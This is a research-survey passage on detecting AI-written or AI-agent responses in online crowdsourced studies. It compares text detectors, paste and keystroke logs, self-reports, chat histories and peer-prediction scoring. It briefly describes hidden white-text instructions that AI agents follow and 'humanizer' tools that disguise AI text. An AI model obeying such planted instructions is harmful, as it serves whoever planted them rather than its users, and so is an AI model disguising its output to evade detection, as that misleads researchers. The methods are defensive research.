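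The two explanations are much harder to separate in written text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9% of the recent ones. Most of that increase could be real AI use. Some could come from researchers who now write more like chatbots, and the detectors can't show how much.

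In the same study, a model lightly edited the abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones, even though people had supplied the content. A crowd worker who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of a sincere opinion runs a similar risk of being flagged. Huang and colleagues note that people may use AI because English isn't their first language or because they have trouble reading, and they suggest reviewing flagged answers by hand instead of dropping them automatically.

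Researchers can reduce this risk by acting only on verdicts that a text is fully AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found very low false positive rates for such verdicts on essays from before ChatGPT. Also counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

People who hide their AI use may get past a detector more often than honest people do. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, both detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text. But Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 5% of texts disguised with a tool called StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed between a quarter and three-quarters. How well a detector handles disguised text evidently depends on the disguise. When a detector misses disguised text, filtering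 removes some honest people from the human baseline and keeps the people who tried hardest to hide their AI use.

### Human readers

Researchers who don't trust detectors often read the answers themselves. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, people judged whether a person or an AI had written texts for an online study, and were right 76% of the time. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues called the automatic detectors available then "completely unusable", which is no longer true of the best ones.

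An accuracy of 76% is far too low for deciding whose answers to delete. If readers were equally accurate on human and AI-written text, and 10% of the answers were AI-written, only 26% of the answers they rejected would be AI-written.

Readers can notice more when they compare many answers to the same question. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) report in *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* that some answers seemed oddly familiar when they analyzed two surveys run through Prolific in 2025. Two researchers independently read all the open-ended answers and settled on 49 suspicious ones. They then ran these through Scribbr's detector, which rated 38 as entirely AI-generated, four as partly AI-generated and seven as not AI-generated.

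Some similarities are striking. One participant in South Africa and one in the United States both began with "while working on", named a project, described a coding problem, and explained how ChatGPT had helped. Other similarities are weaker evidence. Three students mentioned a low-income or underprivileged background and then described poor access to the internet or learning materials. But the survey had specifically recruited low-income students and asked about their challenges, so honest answers would often have followed the same pattern.

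The detector flagged 38 of the answers that readers suspected, which makes it likely that models wrote many of them. This is only partly independent support, because the readers and the detector both picked out text that sounds like a model. De Souza Santos and colleagues still counted the other seven answers as falsified even though the detector had cleared them, because they resembled the 38 in structure and rhetoric.

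They ran the detector only on the suspicious answers. If it would also have flagged many of the answers that neither reader doubted, its agreement on the 38 is much weaker evidence.

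## What behavioural records and self-reports show about how common AI use is

People and detectors that judge a finished text can use only its wording. A behavioural record adds evidence about how someone entered the answer, such as keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. If one magazine reader types "a bottle of wine" and another pastes the same words from a chatbot, their answers are identical but their records differ. A filter that uses only the record can remove the pasted answer and keep the typed one, so an honest person's risk of removal no longer depends on how much their answer resembles a model's.

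### Copying and pasting

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 American workers in July and August 2025, 150 on Prolific and 100 on MTurk. The survey asked both multiple-choice and open questions about privacy and drones. A script on the page logged copying, pasting, keystrokes and tab switches.

Workers were suspected of using an LLM if they copied at least 10 words of survey text and pasted in at least 10 words of outside text, if they pasted at least once per open question, or if they admitted using AI. Counting pastes per question catches people who give a chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the survey text.

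On the same five-minute survey, this rule flagged 8% of Prolific workers (4 of 50) and 83.7% of MTurk workers (41 of 49). Because the samples were small, the true Prolific rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. No Prolific workers admitted using AI, but 19 MTurk workers did, and the pasting rules had already flagged 17 of them. In two further Prolific surveys, the rule flagged 1 of 50 workers on a longer version and none of 50 whom the researchers had asked not to use AI. Neither result differs significantly from the original 4 of 50.

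Xu and Malkin could not check whether the flagged workers had used a chatbot. They also wrote the rule after reading the answers alongside the logs, and judged it sufficient because it caught every response they had found suspicious. Their choice of rule therefore depended partly on the answers' wording, even though the rule itself ignores wording. Testing a rule fixed in advance on people whose AI use was known would give better evidence.

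Two raters separately judged which answers sounded AI-written. The rule had also flagged 80% of the people they suspected. The raters suspected six people the rule had not flagged, mostly on Prolific, and accepted 11 it had flagged, mostly on MTurk. The rule flagged only five people across all three Prolific surveys, so a filter based on the raters' judgment might have removed about as many Prolific workers without suspicious pasting as with it.

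Researchers can also use behavioural records to test a resemblance filter. One question was whom people would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged workers, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with 1 of the 153 others. If the flags are right, removing everyone who named a scientist would catch about a third of the AI users and wrongly remove fewer than 1% of the rest. But 41 of the flagged workers came from MTurk and 145 of the others came from Prolific, so differences between the platforms may explain part of the gap.

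The same problem affects the other comparisons between the two groups. Flagged workers did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%), although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Many flagged workers probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. They took longer over the survey (a median of about ten minutes, against six), though the difference was not significant. Screening for unusually fast completion would have missed most of them.

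Xu and Malkin then disabled copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk workers. Of these, 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7% of responses, perhaps because the workers had switched off the script. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used an LLM. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 83.7%, which relied mainly on evidence of pasting. They recommend allowing pasting and recording it, which is sensible because blocking it doesn't make careless workers give more considered answers.

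### Counting keystrokes

A 300-character answer that took 20 keystrokes cannot have been typed in full. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used such mismatches to look for AI use in three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or made far too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. They then compared the flagged participants' keystrokes with their final answers by hand, to check whether the participants could have typed those answers.

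A keystroke check confirmed that about 9% of participants had submitted text from elsewhere, despite measures to deter them. The text may have come from a chatbot, but keystroke data can't rule out other sources, such as another person.

The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. The researchers flagged them by their keystrokes, not by the quality of their answers, so this finding isn't circular. At the upper end, leaving this 9% in the data would raise the average score by 0.09 × 1.5, or 0.135 standard deviations. Asher and colleagues simulated experiments with this much undetected outsourcing and found that it could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

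Rilla and colleagues found a much higher figure in a Prolific pilot that recorded copying and pasting on a page with one open question, where 45% of participants did one or both. This is an upper bound on AI use by copying and pasting, since it includes anyone who copied a word to look it up or moved a sentence of their own. In Xu and Malkin's surveys where pasting worked, 30.7% of people copied or pasted something, but only 23% met the stricter rule.

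The preprint's introduction described the 45% as "evidently LLM-mediated responses". The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), reports it as the share of participants who copied or pasted, and adds that many of these participants' responses seemed LLM-generated.

In their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added several bot checks, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, down from 45%. This drop doesn't show how much AI use declined, because participants could have retyped a chatbot's answers. Different checks also flagged different people. Sixteen participants followed an instruction hidden in white text, which a person would not normally see, but only two of them had low scores on a test for bot-like activity.

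### What workers admit

Self-reports avoid the resemblance problem too, but they depend on memory, honesty and the wording of the question. Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked roughly 800 Prolific participants whether they used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions, and promised that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for later studies. Thirty-four percent said they did.

The 34% is a share of people, not of answers. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an account of the study from Stanford, reports that about a quarter of participants used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very frequently. The most common reason was needing help expressing their thoughts, so some of these answers may still have contained the participant's own opinion.

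Participants who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. Even an error-free filter would therefore change who is in the sample. A researcher who removes every AI-assisted answer may need to recruit more people from these groups or give more weight to those who remain.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero also found that human answers from before ChatGPT were more concrete and emotional than model answers, and used more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. Models wrote about the same groups in more neutral and abstract terms. Undetected model answers could therefore make the public look less hostile than it is, and a filter that removes neutral answers could have the opposite effect. The comparison doesn't show how many people use AI, because the researchers generated the model answers themselves.

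In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024) surveyed workers on MTurk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Reported use of generative AI did not change between the two, but MTurk workers reported using it much more often than workers on the other platforms. Xu and Malkin later found this difference between platforms in pasting records.

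In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked 2,500 Prolific workers about their AI use in two ways to test whether people hide it. About a fifth were asked directly, and 11.3% of them said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The others took part in a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Only some of the lists include the statement about AI. If the average count is 1.34 with the statement and 1.20 without it, for example, about 14% of people must have counted it.

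The list experiment gave 14.2%, not significantly higher than the direct answer, so fear of admitting AI use doesn't seem to explain much of the low figure. The figure may still be far too low, since people who have forgotten using AI, or who don't consider it help, will leave it out of both kinds of answer.

### Matching chatbot histories to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues have more direct evidence from 408 donated ChatGPT histories, which cover 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

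Of the 408 workers who donated their records, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for at least one submission. All 408 used it at least weekly, as did about 63% of a follow-up sample from the survey. If weekly users in the survey behaved like the donors, at least 43% of survey participants would have used AI on a study, roughly three to four times the share who reported it. The donors may not be typical, but forgetting probably explains some of the difference. The donors averaged almost 1,750 submissions each, and few people would remember asking a chatbot one question among so many.

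The 1% rate of assisted submissions did not rise detectably over the three years. Classification errors can't have hidden much more assistance in these histories, because workers messaged ChatGPT at all during only 1.76% of submissions. But about three-quarters of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those conversations. Studying only weekly ChatGPT users biases the estimate upward, so the true rate for Prolific as a whole could be higher or lower than 1%.

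A few workers accounted for most of the assistance, with the top 5%, or 21 people, making 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues suggest using records from many studies to find such workers. This avoids judging anyone by the style of one answer, but banning them would exclude far more than their assisted work. The published figures imply that these 21 people made about 82,500 submissions and used ChatGPT on roughly 5.5% of them, so removing all their work would discard about 17 submissions without visible ChatGPT help for every one with it.

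### Automated respondents

Two recent studies estimate how many respondents are software agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five tests that the agents often failed and the people almost never did. These checked for unnatural typing, obedience to hidden instructions, answers that require superhuman knowledge, and other signs of automation. Some of the rejected tests would have been very poor filters because more than 16% of the people failed them.

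On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. The share was 2.4% among people tested in person, which is not significantly lower than on Prolific. The platform rates may overcount AI agents because they may include people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests can miss people who consult a chatbot but type the answer.

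Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found fewer agents. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and automatically checked the environment in which each survey ran. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of LLM agents.

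Prolific funded that study, built the detector and employs two of the authors. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots in a test and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Political scientist Sean Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results because the company has not shared the tool. The objection is fair, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found the lowest rate on Prolific and the highest on MTurk, using tests they developed themselves.

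A dispute over response times shows why such studies need a comparison group. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that unusual patterns in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the concern was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, though they showed that bots could complete such tasks.

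### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main estimates. "Ever" means at least once in a person's time on the platform, not in a particular study.

| Source | Platform and date | What the researchers counted | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, by 2024 | People who ever used LLMs on open survey questions | Self-report | 34% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, July 2026 | People who ever used AI on a study | Self-report | 11–14% |
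| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever used it on a study | Chat histories | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions of all kinds by those users | Chat histories | 1% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, by 2025 | People answering one open question | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | People in three studies | Pasting and keystroke counts | About 9% |
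| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | People in a survey on drones | Pasting or self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | People in the same survey | Pasting or self-report | 83.7% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific, published 2026 | People who failed a test for AI agents | Five tests | 6% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | MTurk, published 2026 | People who failed a test for AI agents | Five tests | 41% |
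| Gordon and colleagues | MTurk, published 2026 | Automated respondents | Environment check | 11–16% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Nine other platforms, published 2026 | Automated respondents | Environment check | At most 1% |

The largest differences between the Prolific figures come from what the researchers counted. A worker who asks a chatbot for help once in 500 studies counts towards an "ever used" figure but hardly affects the share of submissions that used AI. If everyone used AI on 1% of submissions at random, 63% of workers would have used it at least once after 100 submissions. The 68.4% and 1% figures are therefore compatible.

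The kind of task also matters. The 1% from the chat histories covers every type of study, including many that presumably had no open questions, whereas the pasting records come from studies that asked for written answers. About 57% of the assisted submissions in the chat histories involved free-form answers. If a tenth of all submissions had asked for such answers, the rate among those would be nearly 6%, not far below the 8% and 9% in the pasting and keystroke studies. The one-tenth is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that the estimates don't necessarily conflict. People may use AI even more for tedious writing, such as the medical summaries on MTurk, where the estimate from a text detector was 33–46%.

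Differences in precautions against AI use also make the estimates harder to compare. Rothschild and colleagues argue that another recent estimate, by Westwood and Frederick, is likely too high because there is no sign that the study used the usual methods to discourage or detect AI use. This is a reasonable objection to applying one study's rate to another, but Asher and colleagues found a rate of about 9% even with deterrents in place.

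One person may run several MTurk accounts. In Xu and Malkin's baseline survey, 40.8% of MTurk participants came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) concluded that 33% to 56.4% of the accounts in two MTurk studies were probably controlled by someone running several. A few people pasting chatbot answers into many accounts could produce a high rate, so the 83.7% figure is a share of accounts, not necessarily of people. MTurk's closure also makes these figures of little use for planning new studies.

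Researchers should measure AI use in their own study where they can, because a rate from another study may lead them to the wrong decision about filtering. The invented filter in the worked example breaks even at 7.4% contamination, so it would make the human baseline less accurate at 1% and more accurate at 9%.

### Whom a behavioural filter removes

A pasting log records how text entered the page, but not who wrote it. A person who drafts every answer in a word processor would trigger Xu and Malkin's rule without using AI. Xu and Malkin think this is uncommon, since browsers already check spelling, and suggest asking participants not to do it. Dictation can cause a similar error, because a long spoken answer may leave very few keystrokes. Comparing the keystrokes with the text by hand doesn't catch this error, because the person didn't type the answer.

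Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that typing-speed and screen-focus checks, used alone, wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. It also tells researchers not to use Prolific's bot checks if participants need accessibility tools. Prolific's separate checks for LLM use are unsuitable for tasks that require outside research, because honest participants will switch tabs and paste text.

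Tests on supervised people may miss these errors. None of the 211 in-person participants failed Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' typing test, so its false positive rate under those conditions is probably below 2%. But people taking a survey in front of a research assistant have less reason to draft in another program, and may not have their usual dictation software. In a better test, known participants would answer at home on their own devices and record their screens.

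The bias formula also applies to behavioural filters. Suppose that 2% of honest people draft their answers elsewhere, and that their careful revisions make those answers half a standard deviation closer to a model's. Removing these people moves the human average away from the model by 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 standard deviations. Most studies can ignore a bias that small. The bias becomes serious in a study of people who often dictate or draft elsewhere, such as people with certain disabilities, because the filter could remove a large share of the group the study is meant to describe.

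There is some evidence that this kind of filtering can bring data closer to a human benchmark that doesn't depend on the filter. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person, who served as the benchmark. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This doesn't prove that every removal was correct, because the two groups may have held somewhat different opinions anyway.

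People who retype a chatbot's answer can evade rules based on pasting or keystroke counts. Their typing rhythm may still reveal the copying, since people pause and revise more when they compose their own text. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) trained detectors on such patterns. Bucknell University reports that these detectors worked very well under controlled conditions, while methods that used only the finished text often did little better than guessing. Some of the typing-based detectors were initially vulnerable to forged keystrokes.

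Multiple-choice answers offer much less to analyze than typed ones, and tab switching is a weak substitute for keystrokes. In Xu and Malkin's data, a rule based on frequent switching agreed with their main rule for 79.9% of people, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. A worker who asks a chatbot on a phone and then clicks the option it recommends doesn't switch tabs, and the click looks the same as one made without AI.

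## Multiple-choice labels: separating copied answers from honest agreement

Text detectors cannot check multiple-choice labels such as "toxic" or "not toxic", because the worker writes no text. If the behavioural record is also unremarkable, the researcher has only the worker's choices to compare with a model's. Agreement does not prove copying, since a careful worker will also agree with the model whenever the model is right.

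If a model labels 90% of comments correctly and workers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a worker who is right 70% of the time agrees with it on 66% of the comments, and a worker who is always right agrees on 90%. A worker who copies from a chatbot that changes its label on a tenth of the comments also agrees on 90%. A cut-off that catches this copier therefore also removes the worker who is always right, but it can keep the one who is right 70% of the time.

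### Shared mistakes

Braun, Grebe and colleagues make the same point about homework in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026). A well-prepared student can get everything right, so a perfect score is no evidence of AI use. A shared mistake is better evidence, because two people are less likely to choose the same wrong option independently.

Schools have long compared students' answers to detect copying, but the statistics work only when there is a lot of it. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites simulations from 1997 in which one such statistic became reliable only when a student had copied at least 20% of the answers on an 80-question test, or 30% on a 40-question test. These statistics would probably miss a crowd worker who consults a chatbot about a few hard items.

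Another approach looks for people who miss easy questions but get hard ones right. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, mixed chatbots' answers with students' answers to two tests of about 20 questions each. The chatbots' answer patterns were clearly more unusual than the students' when chatbots made up 5% or 10% of the test-takers, but most of the differences were no longer significant at 25%. The smaller sample may explain part of that decline, because the researchers reached 25% by cutting the number of students from 380 to 60. They warn that honest students can also have unusual patterns, for example because of a learning disability.

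Braun and colleagues make tiny changes to the pictures in exam questions that lead chatbots to choose a wrong option the researchers picked in advance, so they don't have to rely on natural mistakes. For a 20-question assignment, they calculate that the method would catch at least 95% of students who copied every answer and wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 others. The rate of wrongly flagged students depends on teachers' estimates of how often honest students would choose the planted options.

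Planted errors nearly satisfy the irreducibility condition, because they make models give answers that people rarely give. But they require a picture and a known correct answer, and researchers who ask whether a comment is offensive, or which of two replies is better, often have neither.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores workers without an answer key, using how their answers relate to other people's. Two people who read the same comment tend to agree because they react to the same words, while someone who clicks at random agrees with them only by chance. Economists proposed the method in 2005 to reward honest answers.

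Chatbots make agreement between workers a less reliable sign of honest work, because two people who copy from the same model may agree with each other more than two honest workers do. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the researcher ask a model the same questions and use its labels to discount this kind of agreement. They compare two ways of doing so.

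The simple score is the share of questions on which a worker agrees with a peer and both differ from the model. A worker who copies the model rarely differs from it and so scores close to zero.

The conditioned score groups the questions by the model's label. Within each group, it measures whether two workers agree on the same question more often than they would by chance. Agreeing with the model can still raise a worker's score, as long as both workers disagree with the model on some of the same questions.

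If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are two workers' honest answers and Z is the model's label, the conditioned score measures

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_{x,y} |P(Xᵢ = x, Xⱼ = y | z) − P(Xᵢ = x | z) · P(Xⱼ = y | z)|

The first term inside the bars is how often the two workers give answers x and y to the same question. The second is how often that pair would occur if their answers were unrelated. The formula adds up the differences between these terms over all pairs of answers, then averages over the model's labels. The result is a form of conditional mutual information, which measures how much one worker's answer helps predict the other's once the model's label is known.

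To calculate a worker's score from data, the researcher takes each question the worker answered and picks a random peer who also answered it. The worker earns a point if their answers agree. The researcher then picks another question that the peer answered and that has the same model label, and subtracts a point if the worker's answer to the first question agrees with the peer's answer to the second. The subtraction removes any advantage from giving a popular answer every time. With more than two options, two answers agree if they occur together more often than expected by chance, so "slightly better" might agree with "clearly better".

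### A worked example

Suppose the model labels 100 of 200 comments toxic and the other 100 not toxic. Two honest workers, A and B, judge the 100 comments it labeled toxic as follows.

| | B says toxic | B says not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says toxic | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A says not toxic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A and B agree on 80% of these comments. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The bonus is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.68, so the conditioned score is 0.12. If the other 100 comments follow the same pattern with the two labels swapped, the overall score is also 0.12.

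In the formula, each of the four cells differs from chance by 0.06, for a total of 0.24. The bonus-and-penalty score is half that because it counts only the two cells where the workers agree.

The next table gives the expected scores of several workers. A is paired with B, and everyone else is paired with A.

| Worker | Simple score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| A, who answers honestly | 0.10 | 0.12 |
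| Copies the model's labels | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always says "not toxic" | 0.10 | 0 |
| Answers honestly and happens to agree with the model every time | 0 | 0 |

The simple score identifies the copier but doesn't distinguish A from two workers who never read the comments. The coin-flipper, for example, differs from the model half the time, and A sometimes happens to differ on the same comments. The conditioned score is zero for all the careless workers, but also for the honest worker in the last row, whose labels are identical to the copier's.

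### What the method assumes

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest score under either of two assumptions, which protect against different kinds of cheating.

The strong assumption is that the researcher's model labels account for everything the copied labels have in common with each other and with the truth. When it holds, the method protects, up to a small error, against every way of using a chatbot, including mixing its answer with one's own judgment. Without it, mixing can raise workers' scores. In an example from the proof, two workers go from 0.56 to 0.64 by answering "yes" whenever either they or their chatbots would. Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical for lazy workers, but people who were openly shown labels in the randomised experiments accepted some and rejected others, so mixtures of human and model judgment do occur.

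The weaker assumption is that, after conditioning on the researcher's labels, two honest workers' answers have more in common than two copiers' answers do, or than a copier's and an honest worker's. This assumption protects only against "naive" cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested both assumptions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. Each model answered every question three times, so that two runs could represent workers who copied its answers and the third could represent the researcher's own run. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments that MTurk workers had labeled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other had 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies that Prolific workers had compared on a five-point scale.

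The strong assumption failed because separate runs of one model had more in common than random answers did, even after conditioning on a third run. The remaining correlation was often much larger when the researcher used a different model than the copiers did.

When the researcher used the same model as the cheater, the weaker assumption held in 99 of 100 comparisons, meaning that two honest workers had more in common than two copiers. The margin was sometimes small, as with GPT-3.5 on the toxicity labels, where two honest workers scored 0.167 and two copiers 0.161. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copiers scored 0.256 and two honest workers 0.225.

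A researcher rarely knows which chatbot each worker used. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each worker's lowest result. This worked well when simulated cheaters chose between two models and the researcher had answers from both. But an honest worker's answers then have to add something beyond each model's answers, and the more models on the list, the more likely the worker is to resemble one of them.

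### Results with simulated cheaters

No real dataset records which workers copied, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated cheaters. They replaced up to 20% of the workers with copiers of a model's labels, up to 20% with random guessers, and up to 20% with "biased" workers, who gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time.

They measured success by AUC (called AUROC in Wang and colleagues' detector tests), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. The table shows average results when the copiers used GPT-4. The middle column gives results for an older peer prediction score that rewards agreement beyond chance but ignores the model's labels.

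| Task | Simple score | Agreement beyond chance | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference between replies | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the first three tasks, using the model's labels improved the older score by only 0.01 or 0.02. The large gain was on preferences, in the one case where the weaker assumption failed. The method could still work there because at most a fifth of the workers were copiers. A copier's randomly chosen peer was therefore usually not a copier, and GPT-4's labels had less in common with people's labels than people's labels had with each other. If most workers had copied from GPT-4, copying could have earned a higher score than honest work.

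The conditioned score rarely fails badly, which is its main advantage. When the copiers used GPT-3.5, the simple score's AUC fell to 0.48 for offensiveness and 0.47 for toxicity, slightly worse than guessing, while the conditioned score reached 0.83 and 0.78. An older method, which estimates each worker's error rate from the group's answers, did better on some preference tests. With GPT-3.5 copiers, for example, its AUC was 0.96 and the conditioned score's was 0.91.

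These figures combine copiers with guessers and biased workers, so they don't measure how well the score detects copying alone. An AUC also doesn't show how many honest people a filter would remove, but we can estimate this roughly by assuming that honest workers' and cheaters' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 80% of the cheaters then also flags 27% of the honest workers if the AUC is 0.85, or 9% if it is 0.94. If a tenth of the workers cheat, three-quarters of the people flagged at an AUC of 0.85 are honest.

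The evaluation treats every original worker as honest, though some scored below the average cheater. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that these workers may also have cheated, or may have received unusually hard questions. Cheating is plausible for the preference data, which come from a project published in 2024, when Prolific workers could already use chatbots. If some of these workers did cheat, some of the apparent false positives are correct detections. But other low scorers may have had opinions close to GPT-4's, and which explanation applies to each worker can't be determined from the labels.

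### Honest workers who add little to the model

The conditioned score partly avoids the circularity of resemblance filters. Worker A agrees with the model on 80% of comments but still scores well, because B gives the same answer as A on half of the comments where A disagrees with the model. A filter based only on agreement with the model would count that 80% against A.

The problem remains for people who agree with the model more often than A does. Suppose worker G departs from the model on only 5% of comments, and A agrees with G on all of those. G's score when paired with A is 0.08. If G departed on only 2% of comments, and A still agreed on all of them, the score would be 0.03. G can't raise the score by being more careful, because G has so few departures for anyone to share.

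Removing the lowest scorers therefore tends to move the human baseline away from the model. If 10% of honest workers agree with the model on 98% of comments and the rest agree on 80%, the true average agreement is 81.8%. Removing the first group lowers the average to 80% and raises measured disagreement with the model from 18.2% to 20%.

A low score can also mean that a worker disagrees with everyone. If someone finds a comment offensive for reasons that few other workers would recognize, differing from the model does not raise their score. The method treats workers as interchangeable when it learns which answers go together, an assumption that Zhang, Pang and colleagues made because data are usually scarce. In a study of offensiveness, where people from different groups may reasonably differ, filtering by this score could remove a minority with a distinctive view along with the workers whose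 answers are closest to the model's.

Whether this matters depends on why the researcher wants the labels. A company that buys human feedback to improve a model has good reason to pay for what the model lacks, so it loses little by dropping an honest worker who adds nothing to what the model already provides. A human baseline has to include that worker because it is meant partly to show how many people answer as the model does.

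Zhang, Pang and colleagues also propose using the distribution of scores to judge a whole dataset, which doesn't require removing anyone's data. Topaz and Bahl take a similar view of group evidence in their study of an economics class at Brown University. The class average fell from 95.7 on a take-home exam to 48.8 on a supervised final, and students' scores on the two exams were almost uncorrelated. AI use could explain this, but so could a difference in the skills tested, and the scores can't identify which students cheated, if any did.

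### As models approach human judgment

The conditioned score depends on people sharing something that the model lacks. The five models tested are now old, and later research suggests that this difference has become small on many labeling tasks.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The authors, all PhD students, labeled the same texts independently, as did 165 crowd workers. The recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students considerably less often.

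GPT-5.5 helped write the labeling instructions, which may have favored the models, but the main findings held for three studies with their original, more detailed instructions. On tasks like these, a crowd worker who copies from a good model will probably match careful readers better than one who works alone. Checking workers against expert labels would then favor the copiers.

Two other comparisons suggest that the size of the difference depends on the task. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an analysis of how language technology papers report their human annotators, the best model agreed with people 79.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and McKay (2025) tested whether a model could join a group of annotators without standing out, and found that it could for film ratings but not for political fact-checking.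 Their test looks for evidence of similarity, so the fact-checking result doesn't prove that the model differed from people.

None of these comparisons includes the conditioned score, and equal agreement rates don't by themselves make it useless. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagree with each other mostly on texts that divide people, which they attribute to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. In an extreme case, everyone, including the model, agrees on 80% of texts and answers the other 20% at random. Two honest workers then have a conditioned score of 0.08. A copier whose chatbot chooses afresh each time also scores 0.08, so the method can't separate them. If the chatbot always gives the same answer, the copier scores zero, but only because the chatbot is more consistent than people, not because the honest workers have any insight that it lacks.

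Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their score may reward shared human errors if models become much better than people. That would be a defect when searching for correct labels, but in a human baseline those errors are part of what the researcher wants to measure.

Better models also make it harder to motivate honest work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when workers have an AI assistant, the cost of sustaining their effort by paying for accuracy or for agreement with peers grows without limit as the assistant's errors become rare. Under the simplest payment schemes, the minimum cost is proportional to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate, so it rises tenfold when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

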